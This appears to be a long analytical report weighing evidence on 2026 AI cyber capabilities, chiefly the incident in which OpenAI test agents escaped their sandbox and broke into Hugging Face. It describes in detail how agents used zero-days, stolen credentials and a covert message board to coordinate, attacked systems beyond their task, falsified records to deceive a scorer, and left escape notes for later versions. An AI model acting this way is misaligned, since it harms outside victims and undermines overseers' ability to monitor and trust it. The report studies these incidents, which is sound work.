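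Outside testers also evaluated the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

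The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a month later a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the first network in 6 of 10.

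### Could small models do the same?

AISLE published a reply within two days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, explained where its data came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, which was much harder. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus were among those who quoted the results, and many sceptics used them as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated.

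A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with six models, three times each. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but only one judged the repaired version safe every time, and three never did.

Suppose that one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw. A model that finds it but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions raises about 100 false alarms. If a tester shows the model only the faulty function, the test can't measure false alarms. The tester has also already chosen where to look, which is especially hard when a flaw depends on how distant parts of a program interact. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared searching the whole program to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking a preselected function to finding one beside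 two pieces of straw.

Fort had acknowledged that his test did not cover searching a whole program, so AISLE tried that next. Its *System Over Model* reported that small models found the FreeBSD flaw, and new FreeBSD bugs that maintainers confirmed, when an automated system led them through the code. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's system on about 50 files with two models that anyone can download. The models could find the flaw, but the system produced so many false positives that it was hard to pick out.

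The critics were therefore right that finding such flaws did not require Mythos, provided someone built a good system around a cheaper model. This is not reassuring, because it means more people can find them. The critics' case was weaker on exploitation. None of Fort's small models found the method Mythos had used to fit its FreeBSD exploit into very little space, and Fort accepted that Mythos stood apart in this kind of inventive step. The small models suggested other approaches, but nobody tested them.

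### Real flaws, inflated severity

In May, curl received a Mythos scan report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. He also wrote that AI tools were significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser.

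Stenberg's verdict on Mythos is weaker evidence than his verdict on AI tools in general. Earlier AI scans had led curl's developers to fix 200 to 300 bugs in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier ones were already gone when Mythos searched the code. Stenberg noted that the model might do better elsewhere. The scan also tested how well Mythos could find flaws, while Anthropic was most worried about its ability to exploit them.

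| Scan of curl | Reported | Maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and AISLE, autumn 2025 | 809 possible issues | About 15% real problems, mostly ordinary bugs |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 not bugs or wrong |

By November, 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but only five described vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Curl had raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few qualified. Stenberg still thought the scanner labeled far too many problems as vulnerabilities, and no user had ever run into most of the problems it found.

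Anthropic's wider results show a similar pattern. In April, it reported that its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, from May, covered 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, judged 90.6% of them to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The samples differ, so these figures don't measure a decline, but they suggest that the early 89% figure was too flattering.

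Progress on fixes was slow. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy" in the data and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, later counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Only 202 of those were marked as fixed, though Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard.

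Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. But those 247 entries are only 9% of the ledger, which is compatible with Anthropic's figure. That share could rise, because most of the other entries were still waiting for a fix. Even if Anthropic's figure is accurate, few entries would be fixed if its model found flaws faster than volunteers could repair them.

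### Ranking the evidence

The evidence below is ranked by how much it persuaded the engineers described here. The ranking is based on a few people who write in public, and the middle places are the least certain.

| Evidence | Effect on opinion | Capability | Autonomy | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirmed flaw | Changed Stenberg's view and the kernel maintainers' | Yes, for finding flaws | Not without a record of the search | No |
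| 2. Personal use | Changed Heelan's expectations | Yes, for the task tried | Yes, since users know what they contributed | Anecdotes only |
| 3. Reproduced exploit | Few public cases, but even a rival vendor found Mythos's exploit work impressive | Yes, for exploitation | Not without a record of the work | No |
| 4. Demonstration | Carlini's account of his method impressed Ptacek | Yes, for the case shown | Only if every step is visible | Rarely |
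| 5. Lab narrative | Prompted action and suspicion | Only as far as readers trust the lab | Only as far as readers trust the lab | Can describe it, but not prove it |
| 6. Benchmark score | Little sign of changing these engineers' minds | Yes, under test conditions | Yes, if nobody helps during the test | Only if the test measures conduct |

The ranking shows which evidence persuaded engineers most, but persuasive evidence can still be narrow. AISI's test on a simulated network changed few maintainers' minds, yet it is better evidence of autonomy than any number of confirmed flaws because the model carried out the whole attack. Maintainers trust a confirmed flaw more because they can check it themselves and already know how difficult the code is.

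Almost none of this evidence shows whether a model would look for flaws or attack a system without being asked, because Heelan, Carlini and AISI all told their models to do so.

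## What happened in the Hugging Face hack, and how did each disclosure change the picture?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and spent more than two days inside its systems. The details became public over six weeks, starting with a notice from Hugging Face, which did not yet know who had attacked it. Hugging Face's logs and a set of software patches soon made the break-in hard to doubt. The usual explanation of why the agents did it turned out to be mostly wrong. Public knowledge of what happened inside OpenAI's network still comes largely from OpenAI.

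### A victim without a suspect

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. An intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran the intruder's code on a machine processing the file. Over a weekend, the intruder moved through several groups of connected machines and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

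Hugging Face made the unusual claim that an AI agent system had driven the attack "end to end". The company had logged more than 17,000 events. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that a lab was testing its own model with the safeguards turned down.

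On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the case one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent and referred to "the attacker's agents". Most readers would have pictured the attacker as a criminal or a spy.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise but did not include them in the notice. Its claim about autonomy had the same weakness as Anthropic's claim about GTG-1002, because a rapid stream of commands doesn't show whether a human or an AI chose the targets. The break-in itself was easier to believe, because a company has little to gain from inventing a hack of its own systems and then apologising for it.

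### OpenAI's admission

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had attacked Hugging Face. The attack happened during ExploitGym, an internal test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that the test would measure their full ability. According to its preliminary findings, the models escaped their sandbox through a zero-day, inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

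After OpenAI admitted that its software had broken into another company, it was hard to maintain that a criminal or a state had run the attack. OpenAI had good reason not to make such an admission falsely. Schneier (2026) later asked, in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. But OpenAI's account could still be incomplete or wrong about how and why the attack happened, even if it was right about who was responsible.

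At this stage only OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare their records. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date.

### The logs and the patches

Hugging Face released a much fuller account on 27 July. It had reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July. The total includes earlier steps in which the agents set up a base on somebody else's machine, so not all of the actions targeted Hugging Face.

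While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that base and could then match the commands in them with the traces on its own platform. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model chosen because the safeguards on commercial models blocked requests containing real attack commands.

The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. This fits OpenAI's explanation well, because a thief inside a platform that hosts other companies' models would probably have taken something more valuable than hacking exercises.

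Another confirmation came from JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the package software through which the agents had escaped. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), also published on 27 July, JFrog acknowledged that OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and told customers who ran their own copies to upgrade. Willison (2026) noticed that the release notes for the repaired version credited OpenAI staff with finding eight separate flaws.

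These records were stronger evidence than OpenAI's own statements because people outside OpenAI had produced or checked them, at some disadvantage to themselves. Hugging Face had collected its logs before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it could not have been looking for evidence to fit OpenAI's story. JFrog had to tell paying customers that its software was unsafe. It also advertised how quickly it had issued a fix, but there would have been nothing to fix if OpenAI had made up the flaws.

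The two sources were not completely independent of OpenAI. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's post for its description of the escape, and OpenAI contributed to the forensic timeline. The eight flaws OpenAI reported included some that its models found during the later review, so the agents did not necessarily use all eight to get out. The logs recorded what the agents did, which is only indirect evidence of why they did it. Hugging Face inferred that they had come to "steal the test solutions", and most people accepted this for the next month.

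The new evidence also made it harder to believe that the agents had simply exploited an obvious weakness. Willison called the attack "very sophisticated". The Hugging Face team thought a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the main difference was speed. Both assessments can be right, since it is remarkable for software to carry out such an attack in a few days without human direction, even if a skilled team could in principle do the same.

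Over the next two days, more of the route became public. Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal Labs, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a Modal customer's system, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. An anonymous source said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Modal customer's system was connected to CyberGym, which suggested that the agents were still working on their test after they escaped. OpenAI later confirmed the connection.

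OpenAI was still publishing much less than its victim. Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23 pages with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its original post.

### Anonymous reports of earlier escapes

On 31 July, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI had found other cases in which agents had escaped containment (carried by Insurance Journal, 2026). One of them said the escapes were limited and that none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's network. Reuters couldn't establish how many escapes there had been, when they had happened or under what circumstances.

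Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, so on its own it was the weakest evidence in the sequence. But it was consistent with what OpenAI had already disclosed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the day before its admission, OpenAI had described pausing a different unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI's 28 July update also mentioned a few accounts that models had accessed during other tests. By the end of July, it was difficult to treat the Hugging Face hack as an isolated accident.

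Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and gone public. OpenAI replied that the story contained inaccuracies, but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which summarised that reporting, said the companies had apparently not communicated until 20 July. It also said an agent had left notes in OpenAI's network for future versions of itself on how to get out.

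The August disclosures allow a fairly good check on these stories. The reported date of first contact was wrong, because OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its own data. The more important claim, that OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible, was correct. The anonymous source's reassurance has held up less well. OpenAI later described agents reaching the internet in May and using other people's Hugging Face credentials, although the source may have been talking about different cases.

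### Two months of messages

OpenAI gave its next account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, where its researchers revealed that the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, but since May they had been using Artifactory as an improvised message board to leave one another notes. In early July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, erased the notes, repaired the flaw the agents had been using and restarted its tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Two days later, the agents had rebuilt the message board by another method.

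Before the talk, most accounts had described "the agent" escaping from a sandbox. The talk described a large group of agents and a problem that was two months old. It also made the containment failure look worse. An unknown flaw in a vendor's software is partly bad luck, but OpenAI had already seen agents compromise Artifactory once, and it restarted the tests with Artifactory still connected.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the events from a video of the talk. His favourite detail was how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

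This changes how one reads OpenAI's statement, in its admission of 21 July, that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI did receive an internal alert on 19 July, but it concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents while they were attacking Hugging Face.

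Hugging Face could confirm the exchange about credentials, and JFrog could confirm the flaws. No independent party had yet published anything based on the agents' messages.

### OpenAI's full report

On 26 August, OpenAI disclosed in a 37-page technical report that the first episode in May was a training exercise involving a spreadsheet. The talk had left a different impression, and Axios had described the episode as a model getting stuck on a cybersecurity test. The task depended on online documents, but the agent had no internet access. After reasoning about this for a long time, it tried to break through Artifactory to reach them. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note asking others to upload it.

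These cases weaken the idea that the agents attacked systems only because their testers had told them to hack. Agents had already shown a habit of looking for forbidden ways around impossible tasks in ordinary office and research work. The attack on Hugging Face began with a hacking test, though, which probably made hacking a more obvious option.

The report also showed that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym agents communicating through Artifactory. They decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this decision. OpenAI said that the managers handling the outage a week later did not realise that the message board existed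 or why it mattered. These facts are among the more believable parts of OpenAI's account, because a company trying to protect its reputation would not volunteer them lightly.

By OpenAI's count, the agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. They then ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing machines, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Once they could run code on one machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

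OpenAI also explained more fully how the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. Besides the credentials, Hugging Face's records contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an account on a third-party service that OpenAI had separately identified as the agents' storage site. Because the two investigations started independently, these matches are stronger evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible than either company's statement alone.

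Between 13 and 19 July, some of the agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 19 July, another internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory, using keys and code the earlier agents had left behind. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, though the two differed in their later training. On 28 July, OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement remains accurate, but it did not cover what had happened inside OpenAI.

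In a summary published with the report, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and tried to explain the agents' behaviour. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded this cheating.

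Other findings in the summary are more flattering to OpenAI. In a test it designed afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on the tests in which the breach happened. Both findings are plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitors using what it learned from this incident, which makes it easier for them to catch the same behaviour in hindsight.

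Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not published the prompt it gave the agents that carried out the attack. OpenAI's report also contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems, so an engineer could learn more about the attack from Hugging Face than from OpenAI.

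### What the outside investigators found

On the same day, two outside organisations published a 91-page investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI's offices, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with a copy of the main message board.

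They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched attacked Hugging Face, but most of the others never found the message board. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. This isn't a fair sample of how the model behaves in general, because the agents that found the board had usually received an impossible task. It does suggest that agents normally joined in once they were stuck and in contact with the others.

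The investigators' biggest correction was about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

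The journalist Casey Newton acknowledged in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that since July he had been repeating the answer-key explanation, which Hugging Face and OpenAI had both published. The explanation was partly right. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, listed finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' less common reasons. In its 26 August summary, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but agreed that worries about the scorer had kept many agents going.

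The transcripts also made it harder to argue that the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. OpenAI published some of the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that an action against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then cited its goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted permission, which it treated as real authorisation. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

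Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Their reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. That is a little reassuring about their intentions, but whom they were trying to fool matters less because people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did. According to Platformer, the investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human to the cheating or hacking, but none did.

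### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators had originally agreed to two days at OpenAI but ended up with six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had identified. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. From this they estimated that their collection included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

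One could object that OpenAI still controlled the investigation, since it chose the dates, provided the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The invitations to return partly weaken this objection, as does the random check, which would probably have exposed a badly skewed selection. The investigators also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

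The limits on what the investigators could examine were more serious. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. According to The Decoder, METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, nobody can tell from this investigation how often the same model would behave similarly under other conditions.

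Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. Sol made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

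Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, took this as evidence that people can't count on AI to protect them from other AI, but that goes further than the case supports. The investigators also said they could not have done the work in the time available without Sol, and Hugging Face had used a different model to reconstruct the attack from its logs. The problem does make some findings more reliable than others. The number of agents on the board is fairly reliable because it came largely from a simple text search. Judgements about why agents joined the attack depended more on Sol's reading, although the investigators checked selected passages themselves.

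The falsified records are less worrying than they first appear. Agents had deliberately altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique. They could not rule out subtler ones, but they would have expected to see some intermediate cases if agents had been hiding their actions on a large scale.

The investigators also disclosed their incentives. They took no payment from OpenAI but used free access to its models, worth roughly $400,000. They wanted other labs to invite outsiders in after serious incidents, and admitted that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Their investigation was not an audit of OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication.

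The least examined period is 13 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator control inside OpenAI. METR and Redwood did not investigate those six days. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, and feared that future agents could hide permanently inside a lab's systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence did not rule out that agents had already done this, though he doubted that they had. The evidence doesn't support that possibility either. OpenAI says that it removed the agents' accounts, started a full rebuild of the affected cluster and shut the models down. It also says that the security company CrowdStrike, which was working for OpenAI, helped validate its key findings.

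### The disclosures and the five questions

The table shows what each disclosure added to the public's knowledge. A dash means that it added little or nothing.

| Disclosure | Capability | Autonomy | Propensity | Containment | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | Broke into several internal systems | AI-driven throughout, operator unknown | – | Hugging Face's data processing was open to attack | – |
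| OpenAI's admission, 21 July | Escaped through a zero-day | Nobody ordered the attack | Agents wanted test answers (later corrected) | OpenAI's sandbox failed | OpenAI expected more such attacks |
| Hugging Face's timeline and JFrog's patches, 27 July | Logs and real flaws supported the claim | About 17,600 actions in under five days | Agents accessed only test-related customer data | JFrog confirmed the flaws in Artifactory | – |
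| Reuters, carried by Insurance Journal, 31 July | – | – | Other escapes, few details | OpenAI was slow to notice | Not an isolated case |
| OpenAI's Black Hat talk, 5 August | Agents pooled their discoveries | Agents coordinated without people | Agents rebuilt the message board | First repair left other routes open | Began in May |
| OpenAI's report and summary, 26 August | Administrator access in under 13 hours | – | Began on ordinary tasks; some agents refused | Staff missed warnings; monitors were off | Cheating rose during one training run |
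| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | Group achieved more than single agents could | Agents assigned one another work | Most wanted to fool the scorer and knew they were out of scope | Not investigated | Not investigated |

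## Are security practitioners right that the agents did not go rogue?

Between August and October 2026, many security practitioners said that the agents had not gone rogue. They argued that the labs had neglected basic isolation and that agents had been leaving tests for years. They were mostly right about the isolation. But some also said that the models' behavior was fine, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later concluded that there was a problem with it.

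People also meant different things by "rogue". Some meant an agent that turns on its makers to pursue a goal of its own, and almost nobody who examined the incidents found such an agent. Others meant an agent that does things nobody authorised, and the labs reported many cases of that.

### The collective eye roll

Snehal Antani runs Horizon3.ai, a company that builds security agents. At the Black Hat conference in August, he said his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*. His co-founder, Anthony Pillitiere, was running a prototype on his home network when it found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. The prototype then got out of the network through a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. Antani said the labs' "fear-mongering" was causing "a collective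 eye roll across the entire practitioner community".

Language models in 2019 could not plan an attack, so the prototype presumably worked quite differently from Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. Antani's story is therefore better evidence about firewalls than about today's models.

A more relevant story comes from Evan Peña, a co-founder of Armadin, another company that builds security agents. In a basic capture-the-flag exercise, one of its agents tried to break out of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that hosted the exercise, because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind it. Armadin had to give its agents rules of engagement and stop them from constantly looking for flags. "The thing's relentless," Peña said. He and Antani thought the labs should have expected this, but Peña's story is also evidence that agents tend to behave this way.

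Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a similar incident at XBOW, whose flaw-finding system topped the HackerOne leaderboard. Seven months before the Hugging Face disclosures, XBOW's staff forgot to switch on the safety guardrails in a lab test. The agent took credentials from a system it had hacked and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace and test its cloud accounts for ways in.

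Other practitioners focused on the labs' mistakes. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quoted Aviv Nahum of Above Security, who saw "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio said that if safety testing depends entirely on the test environment holding, the environment is the vulnerability. Robert Costello of Merlin Group said every company makes human errors, but he expected the leading labs to set the standard for systems that allow for such errors.

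Salvatore Stolfo, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reportedly said that none of the models "went rogue" and they had simply pursued their assigned goals. David Sancho of the security company TrendAI repeated the remark in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*. Sancho agreed, but a distinction he drew weakens the remark. He thought Anthropic's models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's model seemed to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle.

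The strongest version came from a blog post by the vendor Obsidian Security. *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs* denied that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved "a new attack technique, or an alignment failure", and blamed a misconfiguration in both cases. This was already wrong about OpenAI, whose agents had escaped through flaws that the software's maker did not know about.

CSO Online, a trade publication for security managers, interviewed about six professionals in October. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a post on an AI-written blog, reports some of their answers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not "super smart" and had used a hole left by a badly configured containment system. Dan Wallach of RAND, a research institute, complained that the break-in "went on for days, and nobody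 noticed". Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, said the labs "are not as good as they think they are".

The interviewees' explanation was that the labs treated cybersecurity as part of AI safety, a field in which the labs consider themselves the leading experts, and therefore rejected advice from people who had spent decades building sandboxes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to CSO Online. The blog also says the incidents "weren't misalignment", but the experts it quotes talk about containment, monitoring and skill, and none of them makes that claim.

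Lee was about half right about containment. No configuration check would have listed a flaw nobody knew about. But OpenAI chose to connect the vulnerable package software to its sandbox, and reconnected it after agents had compromised it once.

### The practitioners who were alarmed

James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who works on security, agreed that the escapes were not a surprise, but drew the opposite conclusion from Antani. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he called the escapes "quite concerning". His research group had published a paper the year before on making sandboxes harder to escape, when some people still dismissed the danger as "a sci-fi eventuality".

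Mickens also described a "healthy minority" of security researchers who distrusted the announcements. The cynics among them suspected that escapes had happened before and that the labs had publicised these ones to prepare for claiming that they had built human-level AI. He thought this was possible, though he praised the labs for disclosing the incidents. If the cynics are right about the earlier escapes, agents have escaped more often than the public record shows.

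Kristin Lowery of Optiv, which sells security services, told her clients that the agents' behaviour was "not a one-off flaw" but "a repeatable risk pattern". Victor Wieczorek, who leads offensive security at GuidePoint Security, thought businesses could not rely on the labs to police themselves. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) quoted both, along with others who mostly recommended ordinary good practice, such as keeping a list of the agents a company runs and logging what they do.

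In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier called the Hugging Face hack "a major security failure that the company has turned into a PR opportunity", but added that its implications were real. He argued that models can satisfy a request in ways nobody wanted, and that people can never specify a goal completely enough to rule that out. Several of his readers thought he was falling for hype. One commenter defended him by comparing the agent to a chess-playing rat, which is remarkable even if it plays badly.

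### What each model knew about its boundary

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the 2026 incidents as the same kind of event. He told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected their models to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. The models also had different information about the boundary, as far as outsiders can tell.

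The Meta and Moonshot cases support the complaint about sloppy isolation, but they are almost no evidence about the models' propensity to go rogue. Meta disclosed in August that a testing error had given a model internet access and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability at another company. According to TechRadar, Irregular, which ran the tests in Anthropic's incidents, was also testing Meta's model. Axios reported that an agent from Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the model Kimi K3, had also broken out of containment, which the design company ZURB blamed on a badly configured sandbox. None of these reports shows what the models had been told, or whether they realised that their targets were real.

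Google disclosed another case on 18 September, according to Hermes. In May, a Gemini model had entered three outside systems by guessing logins or using credentials it found in a public repository. Heather Adkins, a security vice-president at Google, said the model had thought the systems "were part of the test". Anthropic had given a similar explanation for its own models in July, before testing it.

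The UK institute's case is the hardest to blame on a failed barrier, because AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, described the problem as an agent whose capability was broader than its intended authority.

It isn't clear how well AISI's agents understood that authority. AISI says it had not specifically told them to avoid using the open internet or manipulating people, because earlier models had not seemed to need to be told. But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said its model's two unauthorised actions used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the prompts differed between runs.

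In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. When somebody publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent that had submitted it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. This suggests it knew people would object, although an agent that believed it was playing a hacker in a simulation might have done the same.

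AISI's figures contain a better test of whether the model mattered. It ran seven models on the same two simulated networks:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

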